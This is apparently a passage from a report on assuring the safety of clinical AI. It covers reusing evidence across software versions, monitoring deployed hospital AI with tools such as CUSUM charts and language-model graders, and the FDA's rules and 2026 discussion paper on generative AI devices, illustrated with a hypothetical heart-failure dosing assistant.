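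Zhao suggests partial pooling, in which each group's estimate moves towards the overall average but keeps some of its difference from that average and some of its own uncertainty. A statistician can then use some information from other hospitals to estimate the rate at a small one without assuming they are identical. The statistician still has to decide how much hospitals are likely to differ, and a few sites with no recorded harm provide little evidence about that.

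### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Assessors usually know something about a new version before it is used. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much an old system's record can support confidence in a replacement that the assessor believes is no worse. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is at least as reliable.

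| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

The old record helps most when the new system has had little testing. But the worst-case figure can never fall below 0.1%, the limit the assessor set for the old system, unless there is some chance that the old system has no faults. Having no faults may be believable for a simple program that shuts down a reactor, but hardly for a language model. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the new system is certain to be better.

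Evidence gathered under old conditions can count for much less under new ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a self-driving car that moved from winter to summer conditions with its software unchanged. With 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence added less and less.

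The safety argument for the heart-failure assistant depends entirely on the claim that the update is no worse than the earlier version. Testing both versions on the same cases could support that claim, if someone also checks for cases that the earlier version got right and the update gets wrong, like the 11 cancers in the Transpara comparison.

### Limiting the harm from one error

Another option is to design the system so that its safety depends less on the language model. Littlewood and Strigini recommended separate, simple safety monitors. Under UK nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. The heart-failure assistant could have a small conventional program that blocks any change of more than one dose step and any increase without a recent blood test.

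Suppose the model makes a dangerous suggestion in 1 of 100 consultations, and the program misses 1 in 100 of those. A dangerous suggestion would then get past the program in only 1 of 10,000 consultations. About 300 tests could establish each figure separately, but the program has to be tested on the kinds of dangerous suggestion the model really makes, because both may fail in the same difficult cases. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. At one dangerous suggestion per 100 consultations, collecting 300 real ones would take about 30,000 consultations. The clinic could collect them in shadow deployment or simulation, before any patient depended on the result.

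Limits on individual doses also guard only against serious harm from a single large error. They would not stop the assistant from keeping a dose slightly too high for a year, or from reassuring a breathless patient who needs an ambulance.

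## How can hospitals and developers detect deterioration after launch?

Monitoring is planned, repeated measurement of a system's performance and effects after launch, intended to find problems before many patients are harmed. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 clinicians, computer scientists and other experts. Most of those who worked with AI models could describe one that had failed, but nearly all of these failures were discovered by chance or through improvised checks. One expert recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher remarked that the data made no sense.

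### What hospitals can measure

A hospital can measure what goes into a system, what comes out, how people use it and what happens to patients. For the heart-failure assistant, the measures might be:

| Level | Example | When the signal arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of blood tests that fail to arrive | Same day | Many changes are harmless |
| Outputs | Share of suggestions to raise the dose | Same day | A change may be the right response to sicker patients |
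| Graded outputs | Serious errors that clinicians find in a sample | Days to weeks | Reviewers miss errors and disagree |
| User behaviour | How often nurses overrule the assistant, and how long they take | Days to weeks | Few overrides can mean few errors or little attention |
| Patient outcomes | Hospital admissions, kidney failure | Weeks to years | Rare, late and with many possible causes |

Input checks are good at finding broken connections. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system that logs each run of every imaging model and the exact version used. If a model produces no result, the log records the reason, such as missing image data or a type of scan the model does not support. Without this log, staff could mistake a missing result for a normal one.

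Output checks compare a model's recent outputs with earlier ones. Guan and colleagues list several things to compare, including how often the model makes each prediction and how confident it is. Suppose the heart-failure assistant suggested a higher dose in 8% of consultations last month and 14% this week. The supplier may have changed the foundation model, or a flu outbreak may have made patients sicker. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that anything is wrong.

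User behaviour gives indirect evidence of deterioration. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends tracking clusters of overrides, the time staff take to process each output, IT support requests and near misses. Staff would review these weekly or monthly, and after any incident or software update. If the nurse's typical time to approve a dose fell from 40 seconds to 5, patients could be at greater risk even though the assistant had not changed.

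Users' comments can identify faults that nobody thought to measure. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) grouped clinicians' comments on software that writes consultation notes, and one group concerned medication errors. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) analysed 107 comments on an agent built into a health record. The most common complaint was that it failed to produce structured entries for the patient's chart. The developers made several changes, and the share of comments reporting errors fell from 78.6% in September to 30.0% in December. The agent's actual error rate may have fallen by more or less than that, because users chose what to report.

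Feedback can also decline when a tool moves from pilot to routine use, as Griot and colleagues found in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) considers complaints and reports of serious incidents unlikely to be enough on their own. It recommends that developers track drift and technical stability while hospitals track safety in their own workflows.

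### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Patient outcomes matter most, but they are the hardest signal to use. Suppose an update on 1 January makes the assistant's doses slightly too high, and the resulting kidney damage takes about 90 days to appear. A hospital that needs three weeks of outcomes to recognise a change would not detect the problem until late April.

Hospitals never learn some outcomes, for example because a patient moves away or goes to a different hospital. Other outcomes, such as cancers missed at breast screening, may not be discovered for years.

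Treatment also alters outcomes. In the earlier example, a correct warning led doctors to prevent kidney failure, which made the model look wrong. Clinicians can partly avoid this problem by grading each output against the information available at the time. For example, a reviewer could decide that the assistant was right to tell a breathless patient to call the clinic, whatever happened afterwards. Comparing patients with a hold-out group who go without the system gives better evidence of its effect on health.

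### Monitoring at Stanford

Stanford Health Care, a US hospital group, has published a detailed account of its monitoring. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, divide the work into three parts:

- **System integrity:** whether the software runs without errors, including after changes to the hospital's other computer systems.
- **Performance:** whether its output stays accurate as medical practice and the incoming data change.
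- **Impact:** whether it still benefits clinicians and patients.

Each system has a monitoring plan that states what to measure, when to review it, who must act if a measure changes, and how. Stanford has written plans for 12 systems, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary of the paper. Engineers monitor system integrity, data scientists and clinical informatics specialists monitor performance, and business analysts and the department that uses the tool monitor its impact.

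OwnYourAI also describes two decisions that followed from reviews. One concerned a model that identifies patients who may have peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. According to Stanford Medicine's *Stanford Develops AI Tool to Identify Peripheral Artery Disease*, after the model flags a patient, staff should ask about symptoms, notify the primary care doctor if there are any, and refer the patient to a vascular clinic if appropriate. The review found that measures of this process were below their targets. Stanford changed the workflow, and more patients were then examined for the disease. A hospital that monitored only the model's accuracy could have missed this problem.

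The other review led Stanford to expand its use of a language-model tool that looks for inpatients who might benefit from hospice care. Clinicians respond to each suggestion by choosing an option such as "Not relevant". If that response becomes too common, Stanford adjusts or retires the tool, according to Censinet's *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*.

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford checks its language-model tools. Seven of them perform fixed tasks, such as looking for infections after surgery. Each new tool gets its own set of test cases with answers from clinicians, and staff rerun the tests whenever the underlying model changes. They also periodically re-extract some of the same patients' records, which can reveal a fault in data retrieval or a change in how clinicians write notes.

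Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice tool's suggestions. That figure covers only patients the tool flagged, so it does not measure how many suitable patients the tool missed. Of the patients whom clinicians confirmed as suitable, 20% were referred to inpatient hospice care. Stanford set a much lower target for the infection tool, expecting only 10% of flagged patients to have an infection, because it designed the tool to miss as few infections as possible. Another tool helps select patients for transfer to a less intensive site, which receives about 1,700 transfers a year. Stanford has no performance figure for that tool because it introduced the tool before it consistently collected feedback.

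Stanford also has a chat tool, ChatEHR, that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record. It is harder to monitor because users can ask anything, and only about 5% of them give feedback. Shah and colleagues therefore had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare 719 of its summaries with the patients' records. On average, each summary contained 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradicted it). About half of the summaries had at least two of these errors, yet 73% of users' ratings of patient-history summaries were positive. Many of the errors may have been minor, but a hospital that relied on ratings would have known little about them.

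### The case for formal statistical tests

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after launch. A hospital can monitor a tool without such a plan, but Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured programme among the institutions their experts described. One expert said that five years earlier, nobody at a major academic hospital had been monitoring anything.

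Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring should use tests with known error rates, instead of occasional checks by clinicians. They propose separate tests for changes in the data and for a loss of performance. If M₀ is the model's performance at launch, M₁ is its performance now and τ is the largest acceptable drop, the performance test looks for evidence that:

M₀ − M₁ > τ

The two tests need to be separate because a change in the data can be real but unimportant. With 100,000 patients in each period, a ten-week difference in average age would be statistically significant, but few models would work noticeably worse. An important change can also fail to reach statistical significance when few cases have a confirmed outcome, or label. For example, a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would not be statistically significant if each figure came from only 50 patients with the disease. A result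 of "no significant decline" may therefore just mean that the hospital checked too few cases.

Labels are expensive, so Dolin and colleagues want methods that need fewer of them. In their scheme, a hospital first tests for a change in the data, tests performance only if it finds one, and then looks for the patient groups most affected so it can concentrate its labelling on them. The first step still needs some labels because it includes a test for concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, if a new heart drug made the assistant's usual doses too strong, patients' weights and messages might look much the same at first, and only labelled cases would reveal the problem.

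Repeated testing also causes false alarms. A hospital that tested weekly with a 5% false-alarm rate would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests were independent. Dolin and colleagues cite some of the methods that control this, but their proposal covers only predictive models, not language models. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of the field, describes the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse and varied.

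Language models may need a different approach to monitoring. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, point out that these models were not trained for one task in one population, so a change in patients does not necessarily make them perform worse. They recommend monitoring shared abilities, such as summarising, across all the tasks that use them. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model for three kinds of summary, and each occasionally leaves out information. The errors are too rare in any one task to reveal a pattern, but together they show that the model omits information when the record is too long. The hospital can then fix all three tasks by shortening the input.

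### A cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence over time, so it can detect a modest rise in errors that would be hard to recognise in a single week. Suppose clinicians grade 200 of the assistant's outputs each week. At launch, 2% contain a serious error, and the hospital wants to know quickly if the rate doubles to 4%.

The chart starts at zero. Each graded output changes the total by an amount that reflects how much better a 4% error rate explains the result than a 2% rate does:

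serious error: ln(0.04/0.02) = +0.693

no serious error: ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206

The total never falls below zero, so a long good period cannot cancel out later errors. The hospital investigates when the total reaches an alarm level, which is 5 in this example.

At the original rate, an average week has 4 errors and 196 correct outputs. These would change the total by (4 × 0.693) − (196 × 0.0206), or −1.3, so the chart usually stays near zero. At the higher rate, an average week has 8 errors and the total rises by about 1.6, so it reaches 5 in about three weeks.

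A lower alarm level gives faster detection but more false alarms. The approximate averages are:

| Alarm level | Time to detect a rise to 4% | Time between false alarms at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 weeks | 4 months |
| 5 | 3 weeks | 2–3 years |
| 7 | 4 weeks | 20 years |

A simpler rule is to investigate after any week with nine or more errors. It would detect the rise slightly sooner, after about two and a half weeks, but would give a false alarm about once a year. False alarms also increase with the number of charts. A hospital with 100 charts set at level 5 would have about 37 false alarms a year, and staff might begin to ignore them.

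Detection takes time even when the chart works well. If the assistant produced 2,000 outputs a week in total, a rise from 2% to 4% would cause about 120 extra serious errors in three weeks, which the nurse would have to catch.

The chart also depends on consistent grading. Suppose the hospital set it to detect a rise in the serious error rate from 2% to 4%, but tired reviewers now notice only half of the serious errors. When the true rate doubles to 4%, they still record 2%, so the chart would take two to three years on average to raise an alarm, just as it would if the rate had not changed. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that medical AI researchers have already used CUSUM charts, mostly to detect changes in data or performance in imaging tools.

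### Using language models as graders

A language model can grade all of a busy system's output, while clinicians can grade only a small share. Kellogg and colleagues suggest using the model for frequent screening, with people reviewing the cases it flags.

Suppose the assistant produces 2,000 outputs a week, and 40 of them (2%) contain a serious error. The grader catches 80% of these errors but wrongly flags 3% of the other outputs.

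| | 2% serious errors | 4% serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 40 | 80 |
| Correctly flagged | 32 | 64 |
| Wrongly flagged | 59 | 58 |
| Total flagged | 91 | 122 |

When the number of errors doubles, the number of flags rises by only a third, because most of the original flags were false. If clinicians read every flagged output, however, the number of confirmed errors doubles from 32 to 64. Before the increase, they would find 32 errors a week by reading the 91 flagged outputs, compared with about 4 by reading a random 200. A CUSUM chart of confirmed errors could detect the change within days.

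This works only if the grader can recognise the new errors. If an update made the assistant use an old maximum dose, and the grader had learned the same dose, it would flag none of these errors and clinicians would still confirm about 32 errors a week. To guard against this, clinicians could also read 50 random outputs each week that the grader had passed. At first they would find a serious error about once every five weeks. If the assistant began to make 40 extra errors a week that the grader always missed, they would find more than one a week.

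Hospitals usually validate a grader by comparing its judgements with those of clinicians. Overall agreement can be misleading. If 2% of outputs contained a serious error, a grader that never flagged anything would still agree with clinicians about 98% of the time. The hospital needs to know what share of serious errors the grader catches. At that error rate, clinicians would have to review about 5,000 random outputs to find 100 real errors to test it on. Testers can plant errors to save time, but these may be easier to spot than real ones.

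The grader may change when its supplier updates it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends regularly running the grader on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already graded. If its scores on these cases change, the grader has changed, and a jump in the assistant's apparent error rate may not be real. The fixed cases don't test the grader on new kinds of patients, so clinicians also need to review recent cases.

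A grader's design can prevent it from detecting some errors. Shah and colleagues' method at Stanford checks whether the record supports the statements in a summary, so it cannot detect an important fact that the summary leaves out. Fox and colleagues found that language-model judges were poor at detecting such omissions even when asked to.

Comparing an AI's output with a clinician's report has a similar weakness. Aidoc's *Using a Large Language Model for Postdeployment Monitoring* summarises a study of an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. A language model compared radiologists' reports on 11,999 scans with the tool's results, and radiologists reviewed the disagreements. This takes far less work than reviewing every scan. But if the tool misses a clot and the radiologist does too, perhaps because of automation bias, the comparison won't flag the scan.

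Several graders may do better than one. The FDA is paying for an 18-month study of this idea, described in Jasmine Pennic's *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (2026). Cognita Imaging will have a jury of language models grade human- and AI-written radiology reports for about a million examinations. Radiologists will review significant disagreements and try to determine whether the report or the jury was wrong. Conventional studies, in which radiologists read the scans, cover only a few hundred cases. A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 examinations would have about a 3% chance of appearing among 300 cases, but should appear about 100 times among a million.

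A jury of models helps less if the models make the same mistakes. If each of three models missed 20% of errors independently, all three would miss only 0.8%. If they all missed the same errors, the jury would still miss 20%, and radiologists who reviewed only disagreements would never see those cases.

Other methods try to warn clinicians about individual results. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes using a set of additional models to assess how uncertain each result is from an AI tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. A radiologist could then take extra care with a doubtful scan. The warning depends on the additional models not making the same mistakes as the tool.

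### Monitoring autonomous heart-failure care

Giving an AI assistant more autonomy removes some of the signals used to monitor it. While a nurse approves each dose change, the hospital can count how often she overrules the assistant. Once the assistant can make small changes without approval, the hospital has no overrides to count for those changes and has to pay clinicians to review a sample of them.

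This problem will affect ADVOCATE, the US government programme that funds AI agents for heart failure. According to Fred Pennic's *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), the agents are meant to adjust heart-failure drugs using data from scales, blood-pressure cuffs and health records, and to alert a clinician when a patient is getting dangerously worse. UpDoc's work will last 39 months. Independent assessors will first compare the agent's reasoning with that of cardiologists. Clinical trials will follow under an FDA exemption that lets researchers study a device before it is authorised. Finally, several health systems will compare care with the agent to standard care.

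The final comparison could avoid much of the difficulty with altered outcomes, because patients under standard care would show what happens without the agent. But hospitals might use such an agent for much longer than 39 months, and after the comparison ends they will need another way to tell whether a later version still helps.

### What to decide before launch

A hospital should decide how it will respond to bad results before it has any. Otherwise, staff who have come to depend on a system may find reasons to explain them away. For the heart-failure assistant, part of the plan might be:

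| Signal | Threshold | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing blood tests | More than 5% by 10 a.m. | IT lead | Stop dose suggestions for affected patients |
| CUSUM chart | Total reaches 5 | Lead cardiologist | Investigate within a day; a second nurse checks every dose increase |
| Planted errors | Nurses catch fewer than 80% in a month | Nursing manager | Reduce workload and retrain |
| Serious harm possibly due to the assistant | One case | Cardiologist on call | Switch off the assistant the same day |

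Each threshold should have a named owner. Owens and colleagues found that many professions take part in hospital AI, but often none takes responsibility for maintaining it. They also suggest that some institutions have a reason not to look for problems, since they may avoid liability for harms they did not know about. IHI, a US healthcare improvement organisation, reports that some hospitals assign each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Even then, one person should have the authority to switch the system off without waiting for the others. If the decision had to wait for a monthly committee meeting, a problem that took three weeks to detect could continue for another four.

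The hospital also needs a fallback that its staff can manage. If 500 patients use the assistant and a phone call takes eight minutes, calling everyone daily would take nurses 67 hours a day. They could instead phone patients whose dose had changed in the past two weeks and send the others instructions on when to call the clinic. The message should say that the assistant is off, because some patients may otherwise wait for its advice. Returning to an earlier version of the assistant might be easier if the supplier still offers the foundation model that version used.

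Deskilling can make a fallback unsafe, which is why Kellogg and colleagues also recommend regular practice without AI.

### Cost and small hospitals

Monitoring can be expensive even when the software is cheap. ChatEHR's language models cost Stanford about $1,500 a month. If clinicians spent five minutes on each of the 200 outputs in the CUSUM example, grading one system would take about 17 hours a week, nearly half of a full-time job. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable "if it increases the cost of care by 20%". IHI reports that most health systems do not yet have the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively.

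Small hospitals also have fewer cases to learn from. One that graded 20 outputs a week would take about six months to detect the rise from 2% to 4%. Ten such hospitals using the same version could detect it in about three weeks by pooling their results, though the pooled results might hide a problem at only one of them. They would have to use the same definition of a serious error and record the version in use. Kellogg and colleagues propose shared standards for logging how hospitals use language models that would not require the hospitals to share patient data. FAMOS is a design for a multi-site monitoring service, but its developers have tested it only in simulation. The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, favours shared registries combined with periodic retests on existing data.

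Almost any hospital has the resources for some checks. A small clinic could automatically count missing inputs and dose suggestions each day, and rerun the same 100 test cases after every update. It could focus its limited review time on dose increases and patients with kidney disease. It could require the developer by contract to announce updates in advance and share monitoring results from other customers. If the clinic still couldn't detect a serious decline in reasonable time, it could keep requiring a nurse to approve every dose change, though it would also need to check that the nurse stayed vigilant.

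## What do regulators require now, and what are they considering?

Medical device law covers a clinical AI system if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Two products built on the same language model can therefore face very different rules. The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a passage quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices authorised.

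### What the FDA requires before and after sale

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. More than 96% of AI-enabled devices reached the US market through 510(k) clearance, according to American Hospital Association figures reported by 24x7 Magazine. To get this clearance, the manufacturer shows that a new device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical studies.

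Clearance often involves little evidence from patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public documents for 903 AI devices. The documents reported a clinical performance study at the time of authorisation for 505 devices (56%) and stated that there had been none for 218 (24%). Only 41 of the 505 studies were described as prospective, and 12 were randomised. Some manufacturers may have done studies that the public summaries leave out. But clinical performance studies usually measure a device's accuracy, so even the 56% does not show how many devices had evidence that they improve patients' health.

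After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must investigate complaints, report deaths and serious injuries, and maintain procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products (a quality system). Under the FDA's quality rules, manufacturers must test a released device again when they change its design, as Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*. A generative AI device can perform worse even if its design stays the same, for example when treatments change. The FDA can order studies after sale for some devices, but manufacturers have no general duty to measure an AI device's accuracy on a schedule.

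### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits software that changes several times a year poorly. In a predetermined change control plan, the FDA agrees in advance to specified changes and to how the manufacturer will test them, so the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA accepted the first plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

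FDA guidance from December 2024 divides a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A plan for the heart-failure assistant might look like this:

- **Change:** replace the foundation model with a newer version from the same supplier.
- **Protocol:** run the new version on 2,000 simulated patients and 5,000 past cases, using pass marks set in advance. Have cardiologists examine every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.
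- **Impact:** explain how the change could cause harm, such as by making wrong suggestions more persuasive, and how the company would limit that risk.

The company could not use this plan to stop requiring the nurse to approve each dose, because a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The plan would also not address changes the company did not know about, such as an unannounced update by the supplier. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a standard test every night to catch such updates, and advises device makers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes.

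A plan's usefulness depends on its tests. If the pass marks covered only average accuracy, a company could follow the plan exactly and a new version could still pass while failing on patients with kidney disease.

### Software that escapes the device rules

A 2016 US law excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

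The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that, under the guidance, the FDA considers whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it. The FDA also introduced some flexibility for software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options. In August 2026 the American Hospital Association (AHA) asked the agency to make that flexibility permanent.

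The exclusion assumes that professionals can and will check the software's reasoning. The experiments on automation bias make that doubtful, even for trained doctors. A single recommendation may also be easier to accept without thought than a list that forces a choice. Software can be exempt from device rules because a professional is expected to check it, even if nobody measures how well they do so.

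The exclusion would not cover the heart-failure assistant's messages to patients, because it applies only to support for professionals. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that consumer chatbots were outside the FDA's purview, even though people ask them about their health. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told the publication that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Many companies were focusing on administrative tools until the FDA clarified its requirements.

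A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had by then authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that was generative. Innolitics, however, cites an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025 as evidence that a narrow language-model function can get through the 510(k) process. It describes the product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, not an autonomous AI physician, so the disagreement may be about whether such a product counts as a generative AI device.

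### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The FDA states on its page for the paper that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas. Covington notes that key guidance took years to follow the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, so formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away.

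The FDA starts from the view that generative AI devices are too open-ended for its usual approach of testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs. When users can converse freely, the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for this to be practical, according to a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA is instead considering assessing "competency", an approach loosely modelled on how medicine trains and examines doctors. It would evaluate the finished product rather than the foundation model alone.

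#### Two measures of risk

The FDA would first place each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the function acts:

1. It gives information without directing anyone, as a heart-disease risk score does.
2. It directs someone towards an action, such as seeking emergency care.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It takes action autonomously.

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash carries little risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital carries a lot. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the AI acts autonomously in both cases.

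The heart-failure assistant would probably begin at the third level, because a nurse approves each dose change. If the hospital later let small dose changes go straight to patients without a nurse's approval, the assistant would move closer to the fourth level, even if its software stayed the same. The potential harm is similar to that of adjusting a patient's insulin, which Innolitics lists among the FDA's high-consequence examples.

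Several details of the framework address problems that a benchmark that tests single replies would miss. A conversation can start with general information and become more directive, so the FDA is considering how to assess realistic exchanges over several turns. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an answer less directive. Sending too many or too few people to hospital would count as a failure. Functions used by patients might rank as riskier than those used by professionals, because patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer.

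The FDA has not specified how much evidence it would require for each combination of independence and harm. Covington also points out that it is unclear how the two axes relate to the three existing device classes.

#### Benchmarking

The next step would be to test the finished product on ten kinds of ability, chosen based on its use and risk. The tests of the heart-failure assistant in this table are invented.

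| Ability | Possible test of the heart-failure assistant |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Breathlessness gets worse over several messages |
| Staying within its intended use | A patient claims that a cardiologist approved a double dose |
| Expressing uncertainty | Two scales give different weights |
| Clinical knowledge | The patient starts taking ibuprofen |
| Gathering information | The patient gains weight after missing tablets but does not mention them |
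| Calculation | The patient gives a weight in pounds |
| Communication | A patient with limited reading skills needs to change a dose |
| Consistency | The same facts arrive in different words or a different order |
| Performance across groups | Patients write in different dialects |
| Acting safely as an agent | A search for the latest blood test fails |

The manufacturer would set its methods and pass marks in advance. The people judging the answers should be independent of both the manufacturer and the foundation model's developer. A language model could also act as a judge, but it should be just as independent. The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks can be contaminated, that scores on them can be close to the maximum, and that their questions can be unrepresentative. It asks whether independent organisations could maintain the test sets and do some of the assessment.

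#### Clinical confirmation

Benchmarking may not show how a device performs in real clinical use, so the FDA would add "clinical confirmation". The agency lists five methods, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure: testing on past patient data, shadow deployment, conversations with actors, review of real cases by clinicians, and prospective studies. Some devices might not need a prospective study.

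That flexibility carries a risk because neither past data nor shadow deployment could reveal the errors that Bean and colleagues found when people interpreted a model's advice. A device used by patients would therefore also need a test in which people receive its output and decide what to do.

An open-ended reply often can't be checked against a single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing it with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a "median clinician". These standards could lead to different decisions, because an assistant that made fewer mistakes than the median nurse might still do much worse than a panel of cardiologists with time to confer. The agency also asks how large the studies should be, but has not proposed an answer.

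#### Checks after sale

The FDA describes three ways to keep checking a device after release:

- **Repeat benchmarking:** run the original tests again and compare the scores with thresholds set in advance.
- **Sampled clinician review:** have independent clinicians examine some of the device's real inputs and outputs.
- **Drift monitoring:** look for a decline in performance over time.

Repeating a benchmark with fixed questions would not reveal that patients or treatments had changed. All three methods could miss that nurses had become less careful, unless the reviewers also looked at what the nurses did.

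The FDA also asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and how to divide the work among manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and professional bodies.

For updates, it is considering a range of controls. For a small change, a manufacturer might only have to keep a record in its own quality system, but it might need FDA authorisation before making a larger one. Predetermined change control plans would fall between these two controls. The scores from the original assessment would serve as a baseline for the updated device.

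#### Foundation models and agents

A company that builds on another company's model may know little about how that model works. The FDA is considering a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to announce updates. A device maker could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. The lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared this to how a maker of gel capsules can show the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company that uses the capsules.

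A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, which is the obvious weakness. General-purpose model developers have what the FDA calls "limited incentive to disclose", and medical devices may be a small part of their business. A file would also need updating each time the model changed.

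The FDA asks whether AI agents need extra checks because they take several steps without approval, use other software and give people fewer chances to intervene. It does not propose separate rules for them. One benchmark would test whether an agent recognises errors in its tools and stops for human approval before doing something irreversible.

### Would stronger monitoring justify weaker evidence before sale?

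The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring once the device is on the market.

Innolitics, which has lobbied for this trade since 2024, argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a device in one group of people, months before launch. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Companies could also pay for it out of sales, while a large study before launch could bankrupt a small company. Innolitics has a commercial interest in easier authorisation, but its description of the limits of early studies matches trials such as MASAI and AMIE, in which the software had changed before the results appeared or even during the study. Delaying a new device can also harm patients if it is better than their present care.

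The main objection is that patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Suppose the heart-failure assistant causes serious harm in 5 of every 10,000 consultations. If the FDA required 30,000 consultations without serious harm before sale, the assistant would almost certainly fail. If the FDA required only 3,000, the assistant would have a 22% chance of passing.

The outcome depends on how many people use it and how soon anyone notices the harm. Suppose each patient has one consultation a day, and the harm is kidney damage that takes 90 days to appear.

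| Patients using the assistant | Serious harms in the first 90 days |
|---|---|
| 200 | About 9 |
| 20,000 | About 900 |

Better monitoring would not shorten the 90 days. Limiting the first release to 200 patients would prevent most of the harm, and a separate program that blocked dangerous doses might too. The trade-off is easier to defend for errors that staff can see and correct the same day, such as a missing blood test. It is also easier to defend if someone has the authority to withdraw the device quickly and patients have other care to return to.

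Routine monitoring also cannot replace a comparison with similar patients in ordinary care. A company that postponed its trial until the product was on sale might find it harder to recruit a comparison group, because patients could ask for the product instead. The FDA would need to require the comparison as a condition of its original decision.

Lenz thinks that the FDA may need new legal authority for the monitoring ideas, whereas the proposals for testing before sale seem to fit its existing processes. She also points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

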